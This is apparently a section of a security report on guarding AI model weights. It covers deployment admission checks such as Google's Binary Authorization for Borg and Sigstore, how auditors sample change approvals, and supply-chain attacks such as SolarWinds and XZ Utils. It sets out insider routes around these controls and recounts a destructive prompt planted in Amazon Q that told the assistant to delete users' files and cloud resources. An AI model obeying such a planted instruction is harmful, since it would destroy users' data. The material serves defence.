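Without an admission check, trusting the weight server's identity means trusting everyone who can start a job under it. In 2019, Google described BAB as a move from "job identity" to "code identity", where a service's privileges belong to specific reviewed code instead of to the people who run it.

Suppose the engineer writes a short program that copies the weights. If she submits it under the weight server's identity, Borg Prime refuses the certificate and the program never starts. She could run it under a test identity with a looser policy, but the storage system wouldn't give that identity the weights.

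The protection fails if another identity with a weaker policy can also read the weights. For instance, a backup service might need the same files, and its policy might require only that code be auditable. The engineer could then run her copying program as a backup job. Google requires BAB protection for every identity with access to sensitive data, and service owners can also limit access to their data to jobs that meet particular BAB requirements. The owners of the weights could use that option to block the backup service until it has a stricter policy.

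She might instead try to delete the requirement for submitted code from the weight server's policy. Google reviews policies the same way it reviews code, so a colleague would have to approve the deletion. A missing requirement in a short policy file is probably easier to notice than a malicious line in a large program.

### Jobs that are already running

An admission check happens only once, but a job can run for weeks, during which its policy may change. BAB therefore checks at least once a day whether running jobs meet their current policies.

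Suppose the weight server's policy accepts images from main and from an old release branch. On Tuesday the company discovers unreviewed code on the release branch and removes the branch from the policy. New jobs can no longer use the branch, but a server that started on Monday is still running the code. BAB finds the server in its daily check and notifies the owners, who have to replace it. A malicious program could send the weights elsewhere within hours, so the daily check mainly helps to clear out forgotten jobs and is a poor defence against a quick theft.

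The daily check also covers services that have opted out of blocking at deployment, which Google allows in rare cases with a justification. For those services, BAB can report an unreviewed job but can't prevent it from starting.

An engineer can use the emergency override, Google's version of a breakglass procedure, by setting a flag and submitting a justification. BAB then logs the job with a reference to a snapshot of the code and notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the identity. The override also lets deployments continue if BAB itself stops working.

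### What other companies can use

BAB is internal to Google. Other companies mostly run containers on Kubernetes, an open-source counterpart to Borg. Kubernetes starts containers in groups called Pods and can use a program called an admission controller to accept or reject each one.

Google Cloud sells a check of this kind called Binary Authorization. A policy lists the attestors, or trusted signers, whose attestations an image needs. According to Google Cloud, each attestation contains the image's location and hash, signed with the attestor's private key. The attestor can be a build system or a person, such as a tester who signs after trying the program. Guo's example policy requires signatures from both the build system and the testing team.

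The service can therefore require a signature from a person's key, but it can't verify whether a person or a script used the key. The tester also approved an image rather than readable source code, so her signature doesn't show that anyone reviewed the change. A company could write a program that signs the image only if it finds a valid Source Level 4 summary. Binary Authorization would then enforce review indirectly, and the company would have to protect that program as carefully as the build system.

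A policy that required only the build system's signature would accept job A and probably job B, because the official build system made both images. It would apparently accept job C too, because the attestation identifies an image but doesn't cover the flags used to start it.

Google Cloud has a separate feature, continuous validation, for images that are already running. Google Cloud's *Continuous validation overview* explains that the feature reviews Pods at least every 24 hours and logs violations but never stops a Pod. It uses its own policies, which can't block deployments. An older version checked Pods against the policy that blocks deployments, but *Legacy continuous validation deprecation and shutdown* set its end for 1 May 2025. A company that wants both blocking and monitoring now has to write two policies and keep them consistent.

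One of the monitoring checks uses build provenance. According to Google Cloud's *Use the SLSA check*, it tests whether Google's Cloud Build service made the image from a trusted repository, using a build file stored there. The check has no field for reviewers. The guide's example sets up builds from every branch and then checks only the repository, so an image from an engineer's unreviewed branch would pass. A company can add its own conditions, and restricting the branch would be a sensible start.

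Administrators can also turn off enforcement by accident when they add monitoring. According to the guide, the command for adding monitoring alone disables blocking on a cluster that already blocks unapproved images. To keep both, administrators need the setting that combines them.

Kritis is an open-source admission controller that Google introduced alongside Grafeas, a store for information about software. Google Cloud's product is based on the Kritis specification. A Kritis policy names the authorities whose attestations an image needs, according to Shopify's account of using it. Like Google Cloud's check, Kritis can verify that a person's key signed the image but not that the person reviewed the source. Its state of development is unclear, because Guo reported that it already integrated with Grafeas, but Grafeas' *Kritis*, the project's introductory page, still lists Grafeas support for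 a later release.

### Requiring two signatures with Sigstore

Sigstore's policy controller can come closer to BAB, though a company has to write most of the rules itself. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* describes checks on who signed an image and on what signed attestations contain, including build provenance. Rules can also check a Pod's specification, which names the service account (the Pod's identity on Kubernetes) and contains its startup settings, including flags. In principle, a company could require submitted code and approved flags for every Pod that runs as the weight server.

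The way Sigstore combines its rules matters for two-party approval. If P(i) is the set of policies that match image i, and S(p) is the set of signers listed in policy p, the controller admits the image only if

for every p in P(i), at least one s in S(p) has validly signed i

If an administrator lists Alice and Bob as signers in one policy, either of them can approve an image alone. To require both signatures, the administrator can write two policies for the same image, one naming Alice and the other naming Bob. For a larger team, an additional rule can count signatures and require, say, any two out of five.

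Signatures from two people would be evidence of human approval at deployment, which BAB's default policy doesn't require. But the signers would again be approving an image, so they would have to look up its source revision and check that the build system used it. It seems more practical to have people review the source and have the controller verify signed evidence of the review.

By default, the controller checks only the namespaces, or divisions of a cluster, that have opted in with a label. Someone could avoid the check by starting the weight server's image in a namespace without that label. An administrator can reverse the default so that the controller checks every namespace except those on an exclusion list, and a second person should approve changes to that list. Within the namespaces it checks, the controller rejects any image that no policy covers unless an administrator chooses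 otherwise.

Rejecting a Pod also doesn't necessarily stop a user from using its identity. Borg Prime both admits a job and issues its certificate, so a rejected job gets no certificate. In Kubernetes, a user with the right permission can request a token for a service account without starting a Pod. A company that relies on service accounts to protect its weights has to restrict that permission too.

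Sigstore says the controller is still under active development. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:51084* (2026) announced the general release of a tool for running it on OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, so at least one large vendor now supports it.

| System | Can it block a job? | What can it verify? | What evidence of human approval can it use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Authorization for Borg | Yes | Source, build and configuration | Submission to a repository that normally requires review |
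| Binary Authorization on Google Cloud | Yes | Signatures on the image | A signature from a person's key |
| Google Cloud's continuous validation | No | Signatures, builder and source repository, among others | A signature from a person's key |
| Kritis | Yes | Attestations and known vulnerabilities | A signature from a person's key |
| Sigstore's policy controller | Yes | Signatures, attestation contents and, with custom rules, the Pod's settings | Signatures from one or more people, or a signed record of review |

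### Block's experience

Block, a financial technology company, built its own admission check for Kubernetes. The company's *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* explains that the check must verify the signature and also read the signed build information to establish that an image came from a branch requiring two approvals. Block's tests require the check to reject an image with a valid signature if the build information names the wrong build system.

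Block's sample record lists the repository, commit, build system and branch, but no approvals. Like Google, Block appears to infer review from where the code came from, so its result also depends on the branch's rules.

Block's check has to contact other services to fetch and verify signatures, and it has ten seconds to do so for all the images in a Pod. If it runs out of time, Kubernetes normally refuses the Pod. Refusing it is safer for the weights, but an outage in the signature service could then stop engineers from deploying a fix. For the parts of the cluster that Kubernetes itself needs, Block appears to let Pods start when the check fails, and its staff receive an alert.

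To reduce the load, Block stores results for about an hour. It doesn't store temporary failures, because a brief network fault could otherwise block a good image for the rest of the hour.

### Introducing a check without stopping work

If a company suddenly blocks every unapproved image, many of its existing services may be unable to start. Google Cloud offers a dry-run mode that allows every deployment and records the ones the policy would have blocked. Teams can use these records to find what they need to fix, but the policy doesn't block anything until someone turns on enforcement.

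Lees and Chuvakin report that Google began with monitoring and found that its operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically monitors only briefly, to confirm that the rules are correct, and then enforces them. Google asked for volunteers before making BAB mandatory, then appointed someone in each product group to carry out the change.

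Lees and Chuvakin's article is more recent than Google's main description of BAB, which was last updated in May 2024, but it also comes from Google. It switches between the internal system and the commercial product, so some of its advice may not describe what Google does on Borg. Block's account independently supports the general design, but it can't confirm how well Google applies its own version.

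### Exemptions, outside code and administrators

A Google service without access to sensitive data, or with an approved exception, may need only auditable code, and some services can turn BAB off entirely. Google also uses alternative controls for some machine-learning development. Google doesn't say in its description how many services are exempt or how often engineers use the emergency override, so outsiders can't judge how much of Borg the full policy covers.

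An exemption can become dangerous after it is granted. If the weights' owners later let an exempt service read the weights, an engineer could run unreviewed code under that service's identity. The company should therefore check a service's policy each time before granting that service access to the weights, and refuse if the policy is too weak.

Code from outside the company is another gap, because an imported library counts as submitted code once someone submits it, even if nobody at Google reviewed the changes inside it. Companies that run ready-made images from outside have a similar problem, since those images lack the signatures of the company's own build system. Google Cloud lets administrators allowlist such images by name or by hash. An entry that gives only a name would also allow a malicious image uploaded under that name, so a sensitive cluster should list exact hashes.

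Every admission check also depends on the security of the system that enforces it. Anyone who controlled Borg Prime could issue the weight server's certificate to any program. Google says it tightly controls the components that enforce BAB, with automated requirements and additional manual controls, but doesn't explain what they are.

On Kubernetes, an administrator with enough permissions could remove the admission controller, start a program and put the controller back. Lees and Chuvakin recommend keeping the policy, attestors and attestations in separate Google Cloud projects so that they can have different administrators. A company can also write its Binary Authorization settings as code in Terraform, a tool for configuring cloud services, and keep them in a protected repository. If only the pipeline may apply those settings, an administrator needs a second person's approval to change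 them.

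## How auditors test change approval

Customers and investors rarely see a company's branch rules or admission check, so they mostly rely on auditors, who test whether the company controls changes to its software. A clean audit report is weaker evidence of two-party review than it may appear, because most rules auditors apply don't require a second person to approve each change, and the usual test covers a few dozen changes out of thousands.

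### Which rules require a second person

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) requires companies listed in the United States to assess their internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that keep their accounts accurate. At larger companies, an outside auditor also tests those controls, following *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies.

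Financial auditors care about software changes because programs calculate much of what goes into the accounts. An auditor who has tested a program that calculates interest may rely on it the next year without retesting it, but only if the program hasn't changed and the company's controls over program changes still work. The company chooses those controls, and the standard doesn't require two people to approve each change. The auditor judges whether the controls could prevent or detect a material misstatement, which is an error large enough to matter to investors. If a small company has too few staff to divide the work, the auditor considers whether its alternative controls are good enough.

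A SOX audit might never cover the weight server, because auditors don't have to test controls whose failure couldn't plausibly lead to a material misstatement. The PCAOB's definition of internal control covers unauthorised use of assets that could materially affect the accounts, so an auditor could argue that stolen weights count, but auditors are much more likely to test the billing system.

A SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion on a service company's controls, written mainly for its customers. *SOC 2 Academy* (Kirkpatrick, 2019) quotes criterion CC8.1, which requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. The requirement doesn't mention a second person, and a manager who approves a ticket without seeing the code could apparently satisfy it. The criterion also has "points of focus", which guide companies and auditors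 in applying it. According to Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes*, one of them is a process for approving changes before implementation. Cyberday's *CC8.1* lists deployment as a separate point, under which an auditor may well ask whether one person can both write and release a change.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls from the US standards agency. Three of its controls matter most here:

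- CM-3 covers the process for approving changes. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, links it in GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* to formal authorisation, testing and approval before implementation.
- CM-5 requires an organisation to restrict who can make changes. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists it in the baselines, or standard sets of controls, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. In principle, an organisation could meet it by letting one trusted engineer make every change.
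- AC-5 covers separation of duties. In GAO's tests for it, programmers should not be able to move code into production, for example.

CM-5 also has an optional enhancement, CM-5(4), that explicitly requires two people. Cloudaware's *CM-5(4) Access Restrictions for Change* describes it as "dual authorization for implementing changes" to components the organisation chooses. Open Security Architecture places another CM-5 enhancement in the high baseline but lists no baseline for CM-5(4), so an organisation could meet even the high baseline without dual authorisation.

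| Rule | What the organisation must do | Must a second person agree to each change? |
|---|---|---|
| SOX | Have controls that can prevent or detect material misstatements | No, the company chooses its controls |
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | Authorise, document, test and approve changes | Not under the criterion's main sentence |
| NIST CM-3 | Put changes through an approval process | Not necessarily |
| NIST CM-5 | Restrict who can make changes | No |
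| NIST CM-5(4) | Require dual authorisation for changes to chosen components | Yes |
| NIST AC-5 | Divide incompatible duties among people | Not to its content, though more than one person takes part |

Separation of duties can exist without two-party review. If one person writes a program and an operator installs it without reading it, two people took part but only one agreed to the code. If two engineers review each other's changes and the pipeline deploys them, they follow two-party review, but an auditor may object that programmers can move code into production. The company can answer that the pipeline deploys only approved revisions, and the auditor then has to test the merge rule and the admission check.

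### Testing the design and the operation

The PCAOB distinguishes between a control's design and its operation. A well-designed control would meet its purpose if competent people with the right authority used it as prescribed. To test its operation, the auditor checks whether it worked that way in practice.

Suppose the weight server's repository requires one approval but still counts that approval after the author pushes more code. An auditor could sample sixty changes, find an approval for every one and correctly conclude that engineers follow the rule. The design is still deficient, because an author can add unreviewed code after the approval. Suppose the company then fixes that setting, but an administrator switches the rule off for an afternoon. The rule has now failed in operation. If the administrator could switch it off alone, the design was arguably deficient as well.

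An auditor can usually test the control's design with a walkthrough, following one change from the pull request to the running job, questioning the people involved and inspecting the settings along the way. For tests of operation, the PCAOB ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest as asking staff, watching them work, inspecting records and performing the control again, and asking staff is never enough on its own. To test a required approval by performing it again, the auditor could ask an engineer to try merging a harmless, unapproved change and check that the platform blocks it. This would be good evidence that the control worked that day, but the auditor also needs the history of the settings to cover other days.

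The same distinction applies to SOC 2. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period. A customer who wants evidence that engineers followed the approval rule needs a Type 2 report.

A SOX opinion on internal control applies to a particular date, normally the end of the financial year. If a company replaces a faulty control early enough for the auditor to test the new one, the auditor doesn't have to test the old one for that opinion. For example, if a company fixed a faulty review rule in August, its December opinion could still be clean even if an engineer had merged unreviewed code under the old rule in March. The auditor may need to test the old control for the separate audit of the accounts, but only if that audit relies on it. SLSA is stricter because a company can't claim Source Level 4 for revisions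 merged before it enforced two-party review.

### Choosing and checking the sample

To test whether change approval worked, an auditor first obtains a list of the changes that reached production during the period. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, points out that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, for instance, an auditor might sample shipping documents. The closest equivalent for software is the deployment log. If the auditor samples merged pull requests instead, the sample can't include a program that an engineer deployed straight from her laptop.

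The auditor then checks that the list is complete. GAO recommends verifying the parameters the organisation used to extract it, because a wrong date or a missing repository could leave changes out. Comparing two sources can also reveal missing changes. If the deployment log contains 10,000 revisions and the hosting platform has pull requests for only 9,988 of them, the auditor should look at the other twelve before sampling.

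GAO allows one sample to cover several systems only if those systems handle changes and approvals consistently. The weight server has stricter rules than most of the company's software, so it needs its own sample. If it accounted for 1% of all changes, a company-wide random sample of 60 would include none of its changes about 55% of the time.

For each sampled change, the auditor compares the author, the approver and whoever deployed it, and checks the timing. Four changes to the weight server might look like this:

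| Author | Approval | Deployed by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Colleague approved the final revision before the merge | Pipeline | Pass |
| Engineer | Colleague approved, then the engineer added a commit | Pipeline | Deviation |
| Engineer | No record | Engineer | Deviation |
| Engineer | Colleague approved the day after deployment | Pipeline | Deviation, unless it was a valid emergency change |

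A deviation is a case where the company didn't follow its control. The PCAOB tells auditors that they should ordinarily count a change as a deviation if they can't examine it, for example because the record is missing. For emergency changes, GAO expects the organisation to carry out the usual review, testing and approval shortly afterwards, so the auditor should look for both the emergency record and the later review.

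Finally, the auditor checks who can change the rules. According to the PCAOB, sampling generally isn't suitable for controls that depend mainly on segregation of duties. The bypass list, the list of administrators and the history of rule changes are usually short enough to check in full.

In its fiscal 2024 audits of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, GAO found three new deficiencies in configuration management. It withheld the details as sensitive, so outsiders can't tell whether any involved missing approvals.

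### How much a sample can miss

If a fraction p of changes skipped approval, a random sample of n changes from a much larger population misses all of them with probability

(1 − p)^n

For p = 5% and n = 25, this is 0.95^25, or about 28%.

| Share of changes that skipped approval | Chance that a sample of 25 misses them all | Chance that a sample of 60 misses them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |
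| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 0.01% | 99.75% | 99.4% |

*Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large accounting firms. The inputs the firms reported for testing controls imply samples of 22 to 59 items, and firms typically planned to find no deviations. The survey is more than ten years old, but the PCAOB's standard still uses a sample of 60 as an example. If the auditor can tolerate a deviation rate of 5% and finds no deviations in the 60 items, the risk that the true rate is above 5% may be acceptably low. Two or more deviations may make that risk too high. For SOC 2, the audit firm Linford & Co says auditors also weigh the sampling method, the sample size and the tolerable rate of deviation.

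Auditors use much smaller samples for controls that operate less often. GAO suggests testing two of the four instances of a quarterly control and five to nine of the 52 instances of a weekly one. If a company reviews its bypass list every quarter, its auditor might look at only two of those reviews.

The percentages in the table apply only to random samples. Five of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed also allowed "haphazard" selection, in which the auditor picks items without a formal method. An auditor who unconsciously favours large or well-documented changes could miss more deviations than the table suggests.

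A tolerable rate of 5% would allow 500 unapproved changes in a year with 10,000 changes. This can be reasonable for financial accounts. The PCAOB notes that a payment without the required approval may still be a proper payment, so errors are normally less common than missing approvals. It also accepts that a control can be effective without working every time. The same tolerance is too high for protecting model weights, because a thief may need only one unapproved change to steal them.

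Suppose exactly one of the 10,000 changes was malicious. A random sample of 25 has a 0.25% chance of including it, and a sample of 60 has a 0.6% chance. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to test 9,500 changes. Even then, the auditor might pass the malicious change if an accomplice or a careless colleague had approved it, because the test compares names, revisions and times but doesn't normally involve reading the code.

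Sampling can therefore detect a company whose engineers often skip approval, but it provides almost no evidence that nobody ever did. If someone deliberately bypassed approval for a sampled change, the auditor shouldn't treat it as just one deviation in sixty, because the PCAOB says intentional irregularities ordinarily call for a broader inquiry than errors do.

### Testing every change

Hosting platforms and pipelines already record most of what the auditor needs, so a script can check every change. GAO gives this as the advantage of automated audit tools. For the weight server, a script could work like this:

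```
for each deployment in the period:
    for each revision added since the previous deployment:
        find the pull request that produced it
        list everyone who approved its final version
        remove the author and the last person to push
        remove anyone who lacked approval rights at the time
        if nobody remains:
            report the revision
```

The inner loop is necessary because one deployment can contain many changes. The script also needs a record of who had approval rights on the day of each merge. With only a current staff list, it would wrongly reject approvals from people who have since left and accept some from people who gained approval rights after the merge.

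If the logs are complete and accurate, this check finds even one missing approval among 10,000 changes. People still have to investigate the results, because a missing approval may have a valid explanation, such as an emergency fix or a change made by an exempt robot. A company with many such exceptions could have hundreds of results to review.

The check depends on reliable logs, because an administrator who bypassed the rule and could edit the log might remove the evidence. GAO says that system administrators shouldn't maintain the logging tools or review the reports they produce. It also expects auditors to verify that an automated tool's results are complete and accurate, because a mistake in the script could hide the same kind of deviation every time the tool runs.

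The PCAOB has amended its standards to deal with large-scale data analysis. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the amendments emphasise controls over information technology and require auditors to evaluate the reliability of certain outside information that companies give them. The changes apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

Even auditors who test every change can't tell whether an approver read the code or whether one person controlled both the author's and the approver's accounts. They test changes after deployment, so their tests can't replace an admission check.

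### Google's automated compliance checks

Google reports that Binary Authorization for Borg, its admission check, also reduced the work of complying with SOX. Previously, staff used a system that helped them manually verify that Google's financial reporting systems met the requirements. Google then automated many of these checks, using the policy that each service already needs for deployment. This let the compliance team cover more services and get more of them to adopt suitable controls.

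Testing the policy is more direct than sampling approvals. If a billing service's policy blocks any job whose code or configuration isn't in the reviewed repository, the auditor can inspect the policy and its history, confirm that enforcement was on, and examine the emergency overrides. The auditor also has to test the repository's approval rule, because Google's check relies on it.

Google doesn't say which checks it automated, how much time this saved or whether its outside auditors accepted the results in place of their own tests. Its account is therefore good evidence that a company can automate such checks, but not that doing so replaces an audit.

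Auditors need to keep testing the approval rule even if software enforces it. The PCAOB lets auditors rely on tests from earlier years for automated controls inside an application, such as an interest calculation, if the company's general controls over program changes are effective and auditors continue to test them. Change approval is one of those general controls.

### Changes written or approved by AI

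The PCAOB's amendments on data analysis don't settle how to audit changes that AI writes or approves. The PCAOB explained in the Federal Register that the amendments address technology-assisted analysis and not specifically other technologies such as AI.

Under the general standard, an auditor must determine whether the person performing a control has the necessary authority and competence. This is a starting point for testing approval of changes written by AI systems. If an AI system wrote a change and an engineer approved it, the auditor should also find out who instructed the system. If it was the same engineer, only one person took part, even though the record shows two names.

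This test is harder to apply when an AI system gives the approval. The PCAOB generally considers an automated control lower risk than one that depends on an individual, provided the surrounding IT controls work. That makes sense for a fixed rule but less for an AI reviewer, though an auditor might class both as automated controls. An AI reviewer may judge the same change differently on two occasions, and a model update may alter its judgements without any change to the company's settings. Before relying on one, an auditor would at least want to give it changes with known faults, measure how many it catches and repeat the test after each update.

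## Software compromises that avoided source code review

SLSA lists several well-known software attacks and claims its framework could have prevented many of them. Two-party review, which is only one part of that framework, would have stopped fewer by itself. In ten attacks between 2018 and 2025, the malicious code usually entered after source code review would have happened, or through a repository that one account could change alone.

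These attacks can be sorted by the four conditions for protecting the weight server, with one adjustment. For published software, the condition about what runs in production becomes one about what users receive. The official channel should deliver only artifacts from the official build.

### Code that entered without a second approval

On 28 March 2021, someone pushed a backdoor to the Git server of PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The commit carried the name of PHP's creator, Rasmus Lerdorf, and was labelled a typo fix (WeLiveSecurity, 2021). Maintainers noticed it in a routine review of new commits, and one of them, Nikita Popov, reverted it. About twelve hours after the first push, someone pushed a second malicious commit under Popov's name.

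Nikita Popov responded to the first commit by revoking Lerdorf's access. He later acknowledged that this made little sense, because anyone with access to the repository could have pushed under a false name. After the second commit, he searched the logs of the program that controlled access to the server and found no record of either push. He therefore blamed a compromise of the server in the first public announcement (Popov, 2021).

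On 6 April, PHP said it no longer believed the server had been compromised. The server also accepted pushes over the web with a password, which bypassed the access-control program. The attacker had logged in this way as both developers, after a few guesses at Popov's username. The attacker may have got the passwords from a leak of the user database, but PHP found no specific evidence of one. SLSA's list still describes the attack as a server compromise.

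If PHP had required a second approval, neither account could have added the backdoor alone. But the attacker had working passwords for two developers. If the review system had accepted the same passwords, the attacker could have proposed the change from one account and approved it from the other. PHP therefore needed stronger logins as well as required approval. It strengthened logins by moving its main repositories to GitHub and requiring two-factor authentication for everyone in its organisation there.

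Contributors found it harder to agree on required approval. One proposed banning direct pushes, and others objected that the ban would not fit their workflow. PHP's developers usually fixed a bug in an older version and merged the fix into newer ones, often resolving conflicts by hand. Automated updates to time zone data would also have needed what one developer called a "pointless" pull request. Some contributors preferred to require signed commits. Signatures would probably have blocked this attacker, who had passwords but apparently no signing keys, though they would not have blocked a developer acting alone.

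According to Wordfence's *PHP Compromised* (2021), the malicious code was live for only a few hours, and only on the development branch for a version due at the end of the year. Wordfence thought it might have been a prank, since the attacker made little effort to hide the code.

The SushiSwap attack of September 2021 is the clearest case for requiring approval of code changes. A contractor for the cryptocurrency exchange changed the website code of its auction platform, MISO. Sonatype's *$3 Million Cryptocurrency Heist Stemmed from a Malicious GitHub Commit* reports that a single commit to a private repository replaced the auction's wallet address with the attacker's. When an auction ended, about 865 ether, worth roughly $3 million, went to that wallet.

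Sushi's *Postmortem, September 18th, 2021* (2021) explains that SushiSwap contributors were supposed to open pull requests and get a review before merging into the master branch, but the branch protection settings didn't enforce this. Everyone else with access to the repository could have seen the commit, but nobody was required to review it. Sushi then turned on branch protection and applied it to administrators too. It recovered all the money in three payments, after talks that included contacting the commit's author.

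Sushi dates the attack to Friday 17 September, but CoinDesk (2021) reported that the money moved on Thursday afternoon. Neither account gives the time of the contractor's commit, so it is unclear how long others had to notice it. A reviewer would have seen one long wallet address replaced by another and would have had to ask whose the new one was.

### The Amazon Q release

In July 2025, an attacker put a destructive prompt into Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that runs inside the code editor VS Code. The prompt told the assistant to delete a user's files and cloud resources. AWS (2025) and AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) together give this account:

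1. AWS's build service, CodeBuild, automatically built pull requests from outsiders.
2. The attacker used such a build to extract the repository's access token from the build machine's memory.
3. The token allowed more than it needed to, and the attacker used it to commit malicious code to the repository.
4. The release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

The first two steps took place before any human review. AWS now strongly recommends against automatically building pull requests from untrusted contributors.

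Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* dates the later steps from public records of GitHub activity. The malicious change reached the main branch on Sunday 13 July, and AWS released it in version 1.84.0 four days later. AWS removed the change on 18 July and released a clean version early the next day. The malicious code was visible in a public repository for five days, and version 1.84.0 was the current release for about 31 hours.

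The change to the main branch altered the packaging script but didn't contain the prompt. With the altered script, production builds replaced a source file with one from elsewhere in the repository, while test builds behaved normally. The finished extension therefore contained a file that was not part of the revision on the main branch. A reviewer could still have caught the attack, because the script's new download step was in plain text.

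AWS says it found the malicious code while investigating a CodeBuild flaw that outside researchers had reported. It also says that a syntax error stopped the prompt from affecting any customer. The Stack quotes Corey Quinn, an AWS expert, who doubted that AWS could be sure of this without inspecting customers' machines.

It's unclear whether requiring approval would have stopped the attack. Zenity Labs could not work out how the commit reached the main branch. If the attacker used the token, as AWS says, either the branch didn't require approval or the token could override the rule. The Stack reported that AWS had not said what permissions the token had. Matt Moore of Chainguard told The Stack that strong branch protection, enforced signing or short-lived credentials might have prevented the attack. Zenity Labs noted that the pull request removing the malicious code had three reviewers, which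 was unusual for that repository.

### A token that could overrule the reviewers

In January 2026, AWS disclosed a near miss in which required approval would not have been enough. After the Amazon Q attack, the security company Wiz examined how other AWS repositories decided whose pull requests to build. Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes the same danger, that an attacker who controls one build can take the credentials in its memory. Some repositories had a filter meant to allow builds only for trusted accounts, but according to The Hacker News (2026), its pattern also accepted an account ID that an outsider could obtain.

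In the repository for AWS's JavaScript toolkit, the exposed token belonged to an automation account with full administrator rights. Anyone holding the token could push directly to the main branch and approve pull requests. An attacker could therefore have opened a harmful pull request from another account and used the token to give the second approval. An administrator can normally also edit the rules that require approval, so the repository did not meet the condition that two people must agree to change those rules.

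AWS (2026) replaced the credentials, checked its other open-source repositories and found no sign in its logs that anyone else had used the weakness. The incident shouldn't be counted as an attack, but it shows why a company checking its own automation should first make sure that no robot account is an administrator of the weight server's repository.

### Artifacts that didn't match the source

SolarWinds sells Orion, which organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders had access to the company's systems by September 2019 and spent that autumn testing whether they could alter Orion's builds, according to iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack*. They then installed a tool on a build server.

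CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool of the same name, which checked once a second whether the server had started to compile Orion. When it had, the tool replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original after the compilation finished. The intruders took care to avoid errors and compiler warnings that might lead a developer to investigate. For example, the tool compared the files with expected hashes before replacing anything.

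SolarWinds found that the intruders had not changed its source repository, so adding reviewers to each commit would not have exposed the attack. Only people able to monitor the build server or compare its output with a separate build could have noticed it.

SolarWinds traced the backdoored builds to 20 February 2020. The intruders removed the backdoor from the build system in June, but SolarWinds didn't learn of the attack until 12 December, when the security company FireEye reported it to them.

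Signed provenance might not have exposed the Orion compromise, because the build system fetched the right revision. An independent rebuild would have been more likely to expose it, if Orion's builds were reproducible and the intruders controlled only one of the two build systems.

Customers could also have stopped the backdoor by blocking Orion's internet access. SolarWinds' chief executive told the US Senate that the backdoor worked only if Orion could reach the internet, which it didn't need to do (Ramakrishna, 2021). The weight server should likewise be able to connect only to the addresses it needs, in case malicious code gets through every earlier check.

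The attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, combined reviewed and unreviewed material. Two releases, in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor aimed at SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had worked on the project for about two years and become a trusted maintainer.

The backdoor had two parts. The release archive contained a build script that was not in the repository, so people who read only the repository could not have found it. That script extracted the harmful code from what looked like damaged test files, which Jia Tan had committed to the repository openly, using a maintainer's ordinary access.

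If an automated system had made the archive from the repository, the script would have been missing and the test files would have done nothing. Required approval might not have kept the test files out, because a compression program needs damaged files for its tests and a reviewer can't read their contents. With a controlled build, Jia Tan would have had to put the script in the repository as well, where a second person could have read it but might not have understood it. The engineer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor about five weeks after the first affected release, while looking into why remote logins had become slightly slower.

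In the event-stream attack of 2018, a volunteer who had taken over this popular JavaScript library from its original author made it depend on another package. According to SLSA, the attacker published a malicious version of that package without changing its source code to match, so anyone who inspected the source would have found nothing wrong.

SLSA argues that provenance for every dependency would have prevented "this particular vector", because the package would not have matched its source. The claim is fair but limited, because the attacker controlled the dependency and could have put the malicious code in its source. Provenance would then have accurately pointed to the malicious source, and a company using the library would have needed its own people to review the update.

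### Official channels that delivered an attacker's code

Codecov provides a tool that measures how much of a program its tests cover. In early 2021, an attacker used leaked credentials to place a malicious script in the storage from which customers downloaded the tool. The attacker didn't need to change Codecov's source code or its build. The script remained there for about two months, until a customer noticed that its hash differed from the one Codecov had published.

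SLSA points out that provenance would have shown that the script didn't come from the expected build. But the storage would still have served the script, so this would have helped only customers whose systems checked the provenance before running it.

In March 2025, an attacker moved the tags of the workflow component tj-actions/changed-files, which likewise delivered malicious code to projects that had changed nothing themselves. Wiz notes that this attack, like the one on Amazon Q, took secrets from the memory of build machines. Projects that had pinned the component to an earlier commit were safe. Rules restricting who can move tags might also have stopped the attacker, depending on the stolen credential's permissions.

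In August 2025, attackers exploited a flawed workflow to steal the publishing token of Nx, a JavaScript build tool. They uploaded malicious versions directly to npm, where they remained available for about five hours. The maintainers had already removed the flawed workflow from the main branch, but an older branch still contained it.

The Shai-Hulud worm spread through hundreds of npm packages the following month. It searched infected machines for credentials, including publishing tokens, and used them to release infected versions of the same maintainers' other packages. A maintainer could have required two approvals for every commit and still lost control of a package this way. Trusted publishing would have removed the long-lived tokens, and requiring a second person's approval at the registry would have protected against the worm still taking over a workflow.

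### The ten attacks compared

| Attack | Where the malicious code entered | How long it lasted | What revealed it | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | A published dependency | More than a month | A user's investigation | Provenance checks and review of dependency updates |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The build server | About four months in builds, almost ten before discovery | A warning from FireEye | Comparing two independent builds |
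| Codecov, 2021 | The download storage | About two months | A customer's hash check | Checking provenance or hashes before use |
| PHP, 2021 | The source repository | A few hours | Review after the commit | Required approval and stronger logins |
| SushiSwap, 2021 | The source repository | Unclear | Apparently the diverted payment | Required approval |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | The release archive and the source repository | About five weeks | Slow logins | Archives built from the repository, with uncertain help from review |
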